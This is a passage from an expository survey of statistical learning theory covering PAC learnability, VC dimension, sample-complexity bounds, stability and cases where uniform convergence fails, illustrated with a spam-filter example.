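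Valiant proved that three kinds of logical formula are learnable. The simplest formulas of this sort are conjunctions, such as "contains *prize* and does not contain *meeting*". With a dictionary of 1,000 words, the learner starts with all 2,000 possible conditions, one for the presence and one for the absence of each word, and deletes every condition that a spam example violates. The true conditions are never violated, so they survive, and the filter therefore never flags legitimate mail. As long as it misses more than a fraction $1/h$ of spam, each new example has at least a $1/h$ chance of deleting something, and only $S = 2{,}000$ conditions are there to delete. Valiant's counting lemma then shows that $2h(S + \ln h)$ examples suffice, which is about 80,000 for $h = 20$. (The 1963 formula does better here. Each word can be required, forbidden or ignored, which makes $3^{1000}$ conjunctions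 and about 22,000 examples.)

Computing time is central to this theory, as it was not to the work in Moscow. Valiant argues from cryptography that some functions are easy to compute but impossible to learn. If a cipher resists an attacker who can obtain the encryption of any chosen message, then no feasible algorithm can work out the encryption function from examples. There are only finitely many circuits of a given size, and by the 1963 formula a moderate sample would rule out all the bad ones. But the attacker cannot find, in a reasonable time, a circuit that fits the sample.

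Learning depends on having enough examples and on being able to search the class quickly. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989) separated these requirements in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*. They proved that a learner with unlimited computing power can learn a class exactly when its VC dimension is finite. For learning to remain efficient as the number of input variables grows, they also required that the VC dimension grow at most polynomially and that a fast randomised algorithm find a consistent rule, meaning one with no training errors.

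Some classes can be shown to be learnable without the general theory. Blumer and colleagues give the example of a man of "medium build", defined as weighing between 150 and 185 pounds and standing between 5'4" and 6'0". The learner does not know these limits. It receives a random sample of men, each labelled as medium or not, and returns the smallest rectangle that contains all the medium ones. This rectangle always lies inside the true one, so errors occur only in the frame between them. If we mark off a strip with probability $\epsilon/4$ along each side of the true rectangle, and every strip contains at least one example, the frame has probability at most $\epsilon$. The chance that some strip is empty is at most $4(1-\epsilon/4)^n \leq 4e^{-\epsilon n/4}$, so $(4/\epsilon)\ln(4/\delta)$ examples are enough to keep it at or below $\delta$. With $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, that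 is 351 men, whatever the distribution of heights and weights.

### A definition of learnability

The modern definition keeps Valiant's two tolerances and leaves out computing time. A class $H$ is *learnable* if there are an algorithm $A$ and a sample size $n_H(\epsilon,\delta)$ such that, for all $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, every distribution $D$ and every $n \geq n_H(\epsilon,\delta)$,

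$$\Pr_S\Big[L_D(A(S)) \leq \inf_{h \in H} L_D(h) + \epsilon\Big] \geq 1-\delta.$$

In words, the excess error is at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Researchers call learning with this guarantee *probably approximately correct*, or PAC, learning, where $\delta$ corresponds to "probably" and $\epsilon$ to "approximately". The *sample complexity* of the class is the smallest sample size for which some algorithm achieves the guarantee.

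This is the *agnostic* version, which makes no assumption about how the labels arise. In the *realisable* version, the guarantee only has to hold for distributions under which some rule in $H$ has zero true error. The lowest error in the class is then zero, so the requirement becomes $L_D(A(S)) \leq \epsilon$. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, calls realisability a very strong assumption but notes that it is standard in the tradition Valiant began. For a spam filter, realisability would mean that nobody ever mislabels a message and that one of the allowed blacklists is perfect.

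An agnostic guarantee has to compare the learner's true error with the lowest true error in the class, because no algorithm can guarantee a small true error for every distribution. If the labels are coin flips, for example, no algorithm can get a true error below one half. A learnable class can therefore be useless, since a class containing only the filter that lets everything through is learnable without any data, even if that filter has a high error.

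The definition fixes the sample size before anyone draws a sample, as the original question requires. Someone choosing a learning method, or deciding how many e-mails to pay people to label, has no trained filter to examine yet and needs to know whether the procedure is likely to work. The probability $1-\delta$ applies to that procedure, over all the samples it might receive. Once a particular filter exists, its owner can test it on held-out mail.

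The guarantee must cover every distribution because the learner does not know which one applies, and a required sample size that depended on $D$ would not help in planning. The sample size must therefore be large enough for the least favourable distribution, even if the actual mail is far easier to sort. Sterkenburg points out that the learner's assumptions go into the choice of class, since the guarantee depends on nothing else.

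A single sample size must also be enough for every distribution and every possible target. Suppose a filter flags a message if its sender's score falls in any of finitely many intervals. A union of $s$ intervals can shatter $2s$ points, so the class of all such unions has infinite VC dimension and is not learnable in this sense. Blumer and colleagues still give a practical algorithm that learns any union of $s$ intervals from a sample whose size grows with $s$. No single size is enough for all targets, so a learner who does not know $s$ cannot tell in advance how much data to collect.

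### Why finite VC dimension decides the matter

For binary classification, the following statements about a class $H$ are equivalent:

1. $H$ has finite VC dimension.
2. Uniform convergence holds for $H$, at a rate that does not depend on the distribution.
3. ERM learns $H$ in the agnostic sense.
4. Some algorithm learns $H$ in the agnostic sense.
5. Some algorithm learns $H$ in the realisable sense.

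(The theorem needs a technical condition on measurability, which the classes people use in practice satisfy.)

The proof shows that each statement in the list implies the next, and that the last implies the first. (1) implies (2) by the 1971 theorem and the Sauer–Shelah lemma. If every rule's training error is within $\epsilon/2$ of its true error, the excess error of ERM is at most $\epsilon$, so (2) implies (3). Since ERM is an algorithm, (3) implies (4). When some rule in the class is perfect, an agnostic learner's excess error equals its true error, so (4) implies (5).

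The step from (5) back to (1) uses a *no-free-lunch* argument, which shows that no learner can succeed if $H$ has infinite VC dimension. Suppose the VC dimension is infinite, and let $n$ be any sample size. Then $H$ shatters some set of $2n$ messages. Let these messages be equally likely, and label each one by tossing a fair coin once. After that, the labels are fixed and free of noise. Because $H$ shatters the set, some rule in $H$ gets every label right, however the coins fell.

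The learner now receives $n$ examples, so it sees at most $n$ of the $2n$ messages. The labels it has seen carry no information about the rest, and on each unseen message any prediction is wrong with probability one half. At least half of the messages are unseen, so the true error, averaged over samples and labellings, is at least $\frac12 \times \frac12 = \frac14$. If the average over all labellings is at least $\frac14$, then at least one labelling gives this learner an expected true error of $\frac14$ or more. For that labelling, let $q$ be the probability that the true error exceeds $\frac18$. The error is never above 1, so

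$$\frac14 \;\leq\; q \cdot 1 + (1-q)\cdot\frac18, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q \geq \frac17.$$

So no learner can guarantee a true error of at most $\frac18$ with probability above $\frac67$ from $n$ examples. This holds for every $n$, so the class is not learnable even in the realisable sense.

The argument also shows what happens in a class of finite VC dimension when data are scarce. The 1,000-word blacklists shatter a set of 1,000 messages. After 500 random draws from that set, a learner has seen on average about 39% of the messages, because some are drawn more than once, and its expected error is about 0.30. A cleverer algorithm would do no better, since the labels of the messages it has seen are unrelated to the labels of the others. Real mail is easier to learn from, because a word that marks one message as spam tends to mark others too. The no-free-lunch argument uses a distribution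 designed to have no such regularities, and a distribution-free guarantee must cover that distribution too.

So in binary classification, if any algorithm can learn a class, ERM can too, and uniform convergence holds for the class. A theorist can therefore determine whether a class is learnable by checking whether uniform convergence holds. This equivalence fails for some other learning problems.

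### How many examples learning takes

The number of examples required grows roughly as $1/\epsilon$ in the realisable case, where some rule is perfect, and as $1/\epsilon^2$ in the agnostic case, where there may be no perfect rule. In the realisable case, a single mistake eliminates a rule, and a rule with true error $\epsilon$ makes its first mistake after about $1/\epsilon$ examples on average. In the agnostic case, the learner may have to distinguish two rules whose true errors differ by $\epsilon$, such as 0.30 and 0.35. With $n$ examples, each training error varies by chance by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$, so telling the two rules apart takes about $1/\epsilon^2$ examples.

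For classes of VC dimension $d$, Blumer and colleagues adapted the ghost-sample proof to the realisable case. A dangerous rule makes no mistakes on the real sample but, with probability at least one half, makes $\epsilon n/2$ or more on the ghost sample. If the random split is to hide the rule's faults in this way, every one of its mistakes in the pool has to land in the ghost half. For $k$ mistakes the probability of that is at most $2^{-k}$, so

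$$\Pr[\text{some consistent rule has true error above } \epsilon] \;\leq\; 2\,m(2n)\,2^{-\epsilon n/2}.$$

The exponent contains $\epsilon$, where the 1971 theorem has $\epsilon^2$. It follows that any learner that returns a consistent rule from the class succeeds with

$$n \;\geq\; \max\Big(\frac{4}{\epsilon}\log_2\frac{2}{\delta},\; \frac{8d}{\epsilon}\log_2\frac{13}{\epsilon}\Big).$$

For rectangles, which have VC dimension 4, this formula gives a sample size of about 5,100 men, compared with 351 from the direct proof. For the linear spam filter, which has VC dimension 1,001, it gives about 1.3 million e-mails when both tolerances are 0.05. In the agnostic case, an excess error of 0.05 requires a margin of 0.025, for which the 1971 theorem gives about 177 million e-mails.

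Blumer and colleagues also gave lower bounds, which apply to every learner. One comes from the no-free-lunch argument on $d$ shattered points. Another uses a message that arrives with probability $\epsilon$ and on which two rules disagree. If the message is missing from the sample, the learner has to guess between the rules, and it needs about $(1/\epsilon)\ln(1/\delta)$ examples to make this unlikely enough. Later work, which they cite, combined the two ideas by putting almost all the probability on one uninformative message and spreading a remainder proportional to $\epsilon$ over the other $d-1$ shattered points. The learner then rarely sees an informative message, and for $\epsilon \leq 1/8$ and $\delta \leq 1/100$ it needs at least $(d-1)/(32\epsilon)$ examples.

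In the agnostic case, lower bounds come from noisy labels. Suppose each of $d$ shattered messages has its own slightly biased coin, which lands heads with probability either $\frac12 + \gamma$ or $\frac12 - \gamma$, and a new toss sets the label each time the message appears. Finding the direction of one coin's bias takes about $1/\gamma^2$ tosses, and the learner must find it for most of the $d$ messages. With $\gamma$ proportional to $\epsilon$, the learner needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ examples.

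| | Realisable | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ rules: sufficient | $\dfrac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}$ | $\dfrac{2\,(\ln N + \ln(2/\delta))}{\epsilon^2}$ |
| VC dimension $d$: sufficient, up to a constant | $\dfrac{d\ln(1/\epsilon) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}$ | $\dfrac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$ |
| VC dimension $d$: necessary, up to a constant | $\dfrac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}$ | $\dfrac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$ |

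The agnostic upper bound in the table is slightly better than the one from the 1971 theorem, which contains an extra logarithm that later proofs removed. Without that logarithm, the upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor, so a distribution-free analysis of the agnostic case can improve on uniform convergence by at most that factor.

However, the constants can be enormous. For the linear filter with $\epsilon = \delta = 0.01$, the realisable lower bound is about 3,100 e-mails and the upper bound is about 8.3 million. The theory proves that the class is learnable and that the number of e-mails needed grows in proportion to $d$, but it is a poor guide to how many to collect.

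Blumer and colleagues point out that the division between classes is sharp. If $d$ is finite, the sample complexity for a fixed class is at most of order $(1/\epsilon)\log(1/\epsilon\delta)$, and if $d$ is infinite, the class is not learnable. So no learnable class needs, for example, a sample that grows exponentially in $1/\epsilon$.

The VC dimension can also give a smaller required sample size than counting rules when the class is finite. Linear filters on messages described by $p$ yes-or-no features can compute at least $2^{p(p-1)/2}$ different functions, so the formula for $N$ rules requires a sample of order $p^2$. Their VC dimension is at most $p+1$, which reduces the requirement to order $p$. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had only the $p^2$ figure in Moscow in 1963, and Chervonenkis recalls that they considered it acceptable.

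### Learnability or error estimation?

The common short account, that uniform convergence bounds were built to study learnability and not to estimate error, is right in substance about learnability, although the word came later. Vapnik and Chervonenkis wanted to know when empirical risk minimization (ERM) works, meaning when the rule with the lowest training error is close to the best rule in the class. Vapnik (2006) states the problem this way in *A Method of Minimizing Empirical Risk for the Problem of Pattern Recognition*, a chapter from a book first published in English in 1982. Their question was about one method, whereas Valiant asked whether any feasible method could succeed. The equivalence theorem later showed that, if computing time is ignored, the two questions have the same answer for binary classification.

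Vovk and colleagues, who worked with Chervonenkis in London, go further and describe the PAC idea as "much later reinvented". This is fair for finite classes in the realisable case, because the 1963 argument already has an unknown distribution, an accuracy, a confidence and a sample size that depends only on the class. It does not include Valiant's limit on computing time.

The Institute of Control Sciences' *Alexey Ya. Chervonenkis*, a biographical page from the Moscow institute under its later name, describes the use of uniform convergence to justify ERM as work from 1971 onwards, suggesting that the theorem came first and the application afterwards. That may be accurate for the detailed convergence rates, but it conflicts with both the memoir and the 1968 announcement on why the theorem was developed.

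The second half of the short account, that the bounds were not meant for estimating error, is much weaker. In the realisable setting of the early work, excess error equals true error, so a proof that the machine learns also gives an upper bound on the error of any consistent rule it returns. According to Vovk and colleagues, the research began with the question of why a rule with no training errors should make few errors on new data. Answering it helps both to study learnability and to estimate error.

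The purposes came apart once the theory allowed training errors, and Vapnik then pursued both. In the same chapter, Vapnik uses the bound for $N$ rules to limit the excess error of ERM and also presents it as a confidence interval for the true error of the rule that ERM selects. He then improves the upper end of that interval. With $a = (\ln N + \ln(1/\delta))/n$, every rule in the class satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

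$$L_D(h) \;\leq\; L_S(h) + a\left(1 + \sqrt{1 + \frac{2L_S(h)}{a}}\right).$$

For 1,000 rules, 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the refined bound limits the true error of a rule with 2% training error to about 5.2%, compared with 9.3% under the plain union bound. Like Bernstein's inequality, the refinement uses the smaller variance of a low error rate. It also connects the realisable and agnostic cases, since its margin is $2a$, of order $1/n$, at zero training error and of order $1/\sqrt n$ at high training error.

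Vapnik and Chervonenkis also proposed using such bounds to choose how complex a class should be, a method called *structural risk minimisation*. The learner trains a rule in each of several classes of increasing complexity, adds the margin for that class to the rule's training error, and keeps the rule with the lowest total. The method uses the bound as an estimate of error computed from the training data.

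Blumer and colleagues recognised the same second use in 1989. They reduced the number of examples needed in the realisable case from order $1/\epsilon^2$ to order $1/\epsilon$, but noted that the older, larger sample lets the learner accurately estimate the true error of any half-space from its training error. This may be necessary when noise leaves no half-space consistent with the data.

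## Can a problem be learned without uniform convergence?

In binary classification, a class is learnable exactly when uniform convergence holds for it. Vapnik tried to extend this equivalence to a much wider range of problems, where it turned out to fail.

### The general learning setting

In Vapnik's *general learning setting*, an example $z$ can be any object, and a bounded loss $\ell(h;z)$ measures how badly a rule $h$ does on it. In clustering, $z$ is a point, $h$ is a set of $k$ centres, and the loss is the squared distance from $z$ to the nearest centre. Classification, regression and density estimation also fit this setting. The definitions of true error, training error and learnability stay the same.

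Uniform convergence is still sufficient for learning, because the proof that ERM has an excess error of at most $2\Delta_S$ works for any loss. A simple case shows that it isn't necessary. To any class for which uniform convergence fails, we can add one rule whose loss on every example is lower than that of all the others. ERM then always picks the new rule, which is also the best one, so a single example is enough, even though the other rules can still have gaps of any size. Adding a rule can't have this effect when the loss only records right or wrong answers, because a class of infinite VC dimension always contains other rules that are right on the whole sample.

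Vapnik regarded such cases as trivial and excluded them with a stronger requirement, *strict consistency*. It requires that, for every number $c$, the lowest training error among the rules whose true error is at least $c$ converges to the lowest true error among those rules. Vapnik proved that ERM meets this requirement exactly when one-sided uniform convergence holds, meaning that no rule's training error stays far below its true error. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) later described other learnable problems without uniform convergence, and these have no dominating rule.

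### A convex problem that defeats ERM

Their example comes from *stochastic convex optimisation*. The rules are the points $w$ in a ball of radius 1. The loss is convex in $w$, so the loss halfway between two points is at most the average of their losses. The loss also changes by no more than the distance $w$ moves.

Suppose each example is a record $x$ with many numerical entries, some of them missing, and the learner wants a point $w$ close to the typical record. The loss is the distance from $w$ to $x$, counting only the entries that the record contains:

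$$\ell(w;(x,\alpha)) = \sqrt{\sum_i \alpha_i (w_i - x_i)^2},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is 1 if entry $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing.

Suppose every entry is 0, and a fair coin decides whether each one is present. The best answer is $w = 0$, with a true error of 0. In a sample of ten records, a given entry is missing from all ten with probability 1 in 1,024. If the records have 1,024 entries, the chance that at least one is missing from all ten is about 63%. If entry $j$ is missing from all ten, let $e_j$ be the point with a 1 in that entry and 0 elsewhere. The sample has no values for entry $j$, so $e_j$ has zero training error and ERM may choose it. But half of all new records contain the entry, so the true error of $e_j$ is one half. With infinitely many entries, every finite sample has some entry missing from all its records, so collecting more data doesn't help.

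Since $w = 0$ also has zero training error, an ERM rule could still succeed here by choosing it. To rule this out, Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors add a small term to the loss, $0.01\sum_i 2^{-i}(w_i-1)^2$, which pulls each entry towards 1 and leaves only one minimiser. Nothing opposes this pull in the entries for which the sample has no data, so the minimiser lies on the edge of the ball. Every ERM rule must choose it and therefore fails, because its true error is at least one half, while that of $w = 0$ is 0.01.

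A *regularised* learner succeeds by minimising $L_S(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, where the second term penalises points far from the origin. In the original problem, if the sample has no data on an entry, only the penalty depends on that entry, so the learner sets it to 0.

In a ball of any radius $r$, the point $re_j$ has a gap of $r/2$, so the penalty does not work by shrinking the class until uniform convergence holds. No fixed radius would suit every distribution either, because the radius has to shrink to zero if every record is 0 and stay at 1 if every record is $e_1$.

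### Stability

The penalty works because it makes the learner's output insensitive to any single example. Let $S^{(i)}$ be the sample $S$ with its $i$-th example replaced by another. A learner $A$ is *stable* if, for every sample, every choice of replacements and every test example $z'$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big|\,\ell(A(S^{(i)});z') - \ell(A(S);z')\,\big| \leq \beta(n),$$

where $\beta(n)$ tends to zero as $n$ grows. (Other definitions delete the example or measure the change differently, and they are not all equivalent.) Uniform convergence is a property of a class, whereas stability is a property of an algorithm.

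A stable learner has a small expected gap. Let the replacement $z_i'$ be a fresh draw from $D$. Swapping $z_i$ and $z_i'$ does not change any probabilities, so the expected loss of $A(S)$ on its own training example $z_i$ equals the expected loss of $A(S^{(i)})$ on $z_i'$. The expected gap is therefore the average difference between the losses of $A(S)$ and $A(S^{(i)})$ on $z_i'$, which is at most $\beta(n)$. The 1971 proof also swaps examples, but this argument does not require counting labellings.

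For the regularised learner, let $w$ and $w'$ be its outputs before and after one replacement. The penalty makes the objective curve upwards, so its value at $w'$ exceeds its minimum at $w$ by at least $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w'-w\|^2$. But $w'$ minimises an objective that differs in only one example, so the excess is at most $\frac{2}{n}\|w'-w\|$. Together these give $\|w'-w\| \leq 4/(\lambda n)$, and the loss on any example changes by no more than that. The penalty itself costs at most $\lambda/2$, so

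$$\mathbb{E}[\text{excess error}] \;\leq\; \frac{\lambda}{2} + \frac{4}{\lambda n} \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{8}{n}} \qquad\text{for } \lambda = \sqrt{8/n}.$$

That is about 0.09 with 1,000 examples and 0.03 with 10,000, in any number of dimensions.

If we count the penalty as part of the loss, the regularised learner is an ERM rule. ERM then learns the problem, but $e_j$ still has a gap of one half, so uniform convergence still fails. No point dominates the others, because the best point depends on the distribution. Vapnik's strict consistency therefore also excludes some nontrivial cases.

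The main theorem of the 2010 paper is that a problem in the general setting is learnable if and only if it has a stable learner that nearly minimises training error. "Nearly" means that the expected gap between the learner's training error and the minimum tends to zero at a rate that does not depend on the distribution. The swapping argument proves the "if" part. For the "only if" part, any learner that works can be run on only $\sqrt n$ of the $n$ examples. Replacing an unused example does not change the output, so the new learner is stable. The unused examples serve as a test set, so the new learner's training error on the whole sample is close to its true error, which is close to the lowest in the class.

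The proof also needs the lowest training error to be close to the lowest true error. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that this holds in every learnable problem, even if the rule with the lowest training error has a high true error. In the missing-entries problem, for example, both minima are 0, although the true error of $e_j$ is one half. So the minimum training error can be a good estimate of the lowest true error in the class even when it is far from the true error of the rule that ERM chose.

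A learner can succeed even when the gap between its training error and its true error is as large as possible. Let the examples be numbers between 0 and 1, let the rules be finite sets of numbers, and let the loss be 1 if the example is in the set and 0 otherwise. One successful learner returns the set of examples in its sample, or the empty set if the sample contains a repeat. For a continuous distribution, the learner's training error is 1 and its true error is 0.

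The stability theorem is harder to use than the VC dimension. Nobody can compute stability from the class alone, so one has to find a stable learner. The paper gives a generic algorithm that learns every learnable problem, but describes it as "completely infeasible" because it searches through all functions from samples to probability distributions over rules. The theorem also gives little information about sample size, because the learner in its proof ignores most of the data. There is a more direct result for ERM. *Learnability and Stability in the General Learning Setting*, an earlier conference paper by the same authors, proves that ERM learns a problem exactly when deleting one training example has, on average, an effect on the loss on that example that vanishes as the sample grows.

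### How much data ERM can waste

In any finite number of dimensions, uniform convergence holds for these convex problems, so ERM succeeds given enough examples. The 2010 example needs about $2^n$ dimensions to make ERM fail with $n$ examples. *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, 2016) reduced this to $6n$.

Feldman's construction uses $2^{p/6}$ directions, no two of them close together. Each example is a random subset of these directions, which includes each one with probability one half. The example's loss at $w$ is the largest component of $w$ along any direction in the subset, or $\frac12$ if that is greater. A point at distance 1 from the origin along one of the directions has loss 1 on examples that include the direction and $\frac12$ on the others, so its true error is $\frac34$, while the origin's is $\frac12$. With at most $p/6$ examples, it is more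 likely than not that at least one direction is in none of them. ERM may then return the point at distance 1 along that direction, which has an excess error of $\frac14$. So in 6,000 dimensions, 1,000 examples are too few for ERM, while the regularised learner has an expected excess error of at most 0.09. Feldman also shows that if the loss is bounded but may be arbitrarily steep, ERM can fail at every sample size even in two dimensions, although the problem is still learnable.

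Uniform convergence can require even more data than ERM. It takes on the order of $p/\epsilon^2$ examples, whereas every ERM rule succeeds with about $p/\epsilon + 1/\epsilon^2$, up to logarithms. Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023) prove this ERM bound in *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization*. With $p = 6{,}000$ dimensions and $\epsilon = 0.05$, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 2.4 million examples for uniform convergence, about 120,000 for ERM and 400 for the best methods.

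In Feldman's problem some minimisers are good, including the origin. Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, construct a problem in $6n$ dimensions with a single minimiser. With probability at least one half, this minimiser is bad, and so is every point whose training error is within about $n^{-3/2}$ of the minimum. The regularised learner's training error is about $n^{-1/2}$ above the minimum, and it avoids these bad points. A learner may therefore need to keep its training error slightly above the minimum to succeed. This is a worst-case result, and ERM may do well on many other convex problems.

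### Classification with many labels

Uniform convergence can also fail in classification if there are infinitely many labels. *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* (Daniely, Sabato and colleagues, 2013; first appeared at a conference in 2011) gives an example with two ERM rules. Suppose there are $N$ items, and each classifier in the class has a set $A$ of them. The classifier labels every item in $A$ with the full list of items in $A$ and every other item "none", so a single example from $A$ reveals the whole classifier.

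The good ERM rule answers "none" everywhere until a list appears in the sample. Its error exceeds $\epsilon$ only if $A$ has probability above $\epsilon$ and no example comes from $A$, so $(1/\epsilon)\ln(1/\delta)$ examples are enough, or 60 when $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.05. When every label in the sample is "none", the bad ERM rule returns the rule whose set consists of all the items not in the sample, which also has zero training error. If there are a million equally likely items and the correct answer is always "none", the returned rule is wrong on more than 99.99% of items after 60 examples. With infinitely many items, no sample size is enough for the bad ERM rule to succeed on every distribution.

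Daniely and colleagues prove that the worst ERM rule for a class needs a sample proportional to the *graph dimension*, up to a logarithm. The graph dimension is the largest number of items on which the class can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers relative to some fixed labelling. The *Natarajan dimension* is the largest number of items on which the class can choose freely between two fixed labels for each item. In the example, the graph dimension is $N$ and the Natarajan dimension is 1. With $k$ labels, the graph dimension is at most about $4.67\log_2 k$ times the Natarajan dimension. Uniform convergence therefore holds for every learnable class if $k$ is finite, although a bad ERM rule may need more data by a factor of order $\ln k$.

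They conjectured, wrongly, that every class has an ERM rule that needs only about as many examples as the Natarajan dimension suggests. In *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (2014), Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz proposed another measure, now called the *DS dimension*. It is the largest number of items for which the class produces some finite set of labellings where, for every labelling in the set and every item, another labelling in the set differs only at that item. As *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (2025) recounts, Brukhim and colleagues proved in 2022 that this dimension determines learnability and that it can be arbitrarily larger than the Natarajan dimension.

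*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning* (Pabbaraju, 2026) settled the realisable sample size, which is proportional to $(d_{DS} + \ln(1/\delta))/\epsilon$, where $d_{DS}$ is the DS dimension. The learner is a majority vote among *one-inclusion* predictors. Such a predictor takes $n$ labelled examples and one new item and lists every labelling of the $n+1$ items that the class can produce. The known labels leave only candidates that differ at the new item, and a rule fixed in advance picks one. Since the new item is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, the expected error is the number of items at which the rule would reject the correct labelling, divided by $n+1$. For half-lines on distinct scores, always picking the candidate that flags fewer messages rejects each labelling at most once, so the expected error is at most $1/(n+1)$. Pabbaraju proved that, for any class,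 some rule rejects each labelling at most $d_{DS}$ times. Like the 1966 argument about the generalised portrait, this one leaves out one example and does not need uniform convergence.

In the agnostic case, both dimensions matter. Up to logarithms, the sample size is

$$\frac{d_{DS}}{\epsilon} + \frac{d_N + \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $d_N$ is the Natarajan dimension. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) offers an interpretation of its own method that fits this formula: the DS dimension governs whether the learner has the correct label among its candidates at all, and the Natarajan dimension governs how hard it is to choose among them.

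### Better learners for two labels

Even with two labels, ERM can need more data than necessary in the realisable case. Consider the class of rules that flag at most $d$ messages, which has VC dimension $d$. Suppose there are $d/\epsilon$ equally likely messages and none is spam. A worst-case ERM rule flags $d$ messages outside the sample, so its true error is $\epsilon$. This remains possible until fewer than $d$ messages are unseen, which takes about $(d/\epsilon)\ln(1/\epsilon)$ examples. For $d = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, that is about 600, compared with $d/\epsilon = 200$.

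Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed the logarithm by taking a majority vote among ERM rules trained on overlapping parts of the sample. Suppose one rule is wrong on a region of probability $q$. A second rule, trained on $n$ other examples, correctly labels all of the roughly $qn$ examples that fall in that region. By the classic realisable bound, its error within the region is about $\frac{d}{qn}\ln\frac{qn}{d}$. Multiplying by $q$ gives the probability that both rules are wrong, $\frac{d}{n}\ln\frac{qn}{d}$. If $q$ is a constant multiple of $d/n$, the logarithm is a constant. Hanneke applies this step recursively. The proof still uses a uniform bound for each rule, but the majority vote usually lies outside the class.

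Simpler votes reach the same optimum. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, showed this for *bagging*, a much older method that trains each voter on a random resample of the data. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved it for a method that splits the sample into three equal blocks, trains an ERM rule on each and takes the majority.

In the agnostic case, ERM needs no such repair if the lowest true error in the class, $L^*$, is well above zero. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) credits the removal of the logarithm from its agnostic bound to sharper methods for bounding the largest deviation, notably Talagrand's from 1994. Between the two cases, when $L^*$ is small but not zero, the known bounds for ERM still contain logarithmic factors. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic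 PAC Algorithm*, give the first learner with the best possible rate at every $L^*$. Its excess error is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{L^*(d+\ln(1/\delta))}{n}} + \frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

"Optimal" here ignores constants, and the constant in their theorem is 200 million. For the linear spam filter with 1,001 parameters, guaranteeing a 5% error in the realisable case requires about 4 trillion e-mails under their theorem, compared with 1.3 million under the 1989 formula for ERM.

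### Fixing the distribution first

All of these results require a single sample size that works for every distribution. In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) ask instead how fast the error falls when the distribution stays fixed and the sample grows. They argue that this is closer to practice, where people measure a *learning curve* by training on larger and larger samples from one source. The learner still has to work for every realisable distribution, but the constants in its rate may depend on the distribution.

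The order of these choices greatly affects the rate a bound can guarantee. Suppose senders' reputation scores are whole numbers, the true rule flags scores up to $a$, and the learner sets its threshold at the highest flagged score it has seen. Let $s$ be the highest score up to $a$ that ever occurs, and let $p$ be its probability. Once $s$ has appeared, the learner makes no more mistakes, so its expected error is at most $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks exponentially. A distribution-free bound must allow for a different $p$ at each sample size, such as $p = 1/n$, so it can guarantee only a rate of $1/n$.

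Bousquet and colleagues prove that, in the realisable case, every class with at least three rules has one of three optimal rates:

- **Exponential.** Every finite class has this rate, because the 1963 bound $N(1-\epsilon)^n$ applies with $\epsilon$ set to the smallest positive true error in the class.
- **Linear, $1/n$.** Half-lines on real-valued scores have this rate, because there may be no last score below the threshold for the learner to find.
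- **Arbitrarily slow.** The class of all (measurable) rules is an example. Some learner's error tends to zero for every distribution, but no rate holds for all of them.

The rate is exponential exactly when the class has no infinite *Littlestone tree*. An infinite Littlestone tree is an endless branching sequence of questions of the form "what is the label of this message?" in which every finite series of answers agrees with some rule in the class. Half-lines on real-valued scores have such a tree, because there is always another score to ask about between those labelled one way and those labelled the other.

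A class can have an exponential rate without being learnable in the distribution-free sense. Suppose messages come in batches, with $k$ messages in batch $k$, and each rule flags some messages from a single batch. The class shatters every batch, so its VC dimension is infinite. But under any one distribution only finitely many messages are spam, and the memorising filter's training examples soon include every spam message that can arrive. The number of examples this takes can't be known in advance, because it depends on the unknown probability of the rarest spam message. Pabbaraju's result gives the same three rates for multiclass problems with countably many labels. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) extends the theory to noisy data.

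### Where uniform convergence is still necessary

Uniform convergence is always sufficient for a class to be learnable, but it is necessary for distribution-free learning only in some settings. These include binary classification and, by a 1997 theorem of Alon and colleagues, regression with bounded values and squared loss.

| Setting | Does uniform convergence hold for every learnable class? | How much more data a bad ERM rule can need |
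|---|---|---|
| Two labels, realisable | Yes | A factor of order $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ |
| Two labels, agnostic | Yes | At most a constant factor |
| $k$ labels | Yes | A further factor of order $\ln k$ |
| Infinitely many labels | No | For some classes, no amount is enough |
| Convex problems in $p$ dimensions | Yes | Order $p/\epsilon$ examples, where $1/\epsilon^2$ suffice |
| Convex problems in infinitely many dimensions | No | For some problems, no amount is enough |

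The counterexamples in the table are all artificial. Shalev-Shwartz et al. left open whether any well-known machine learning application is learnable even though uniform convergence fails.

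## How well does a uniform bound estimate the error of one trained model?

Someone who has trained a spam filter needs to know how often it will be wrong, and no longer whether its class is learnable. A uniform bound applies to this filter because it covers every rule in the class, including the one that training returned. The bound on its error is valid but usually too imprecise to use, even for a small class.

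### Ten inputs and ten thousand examples

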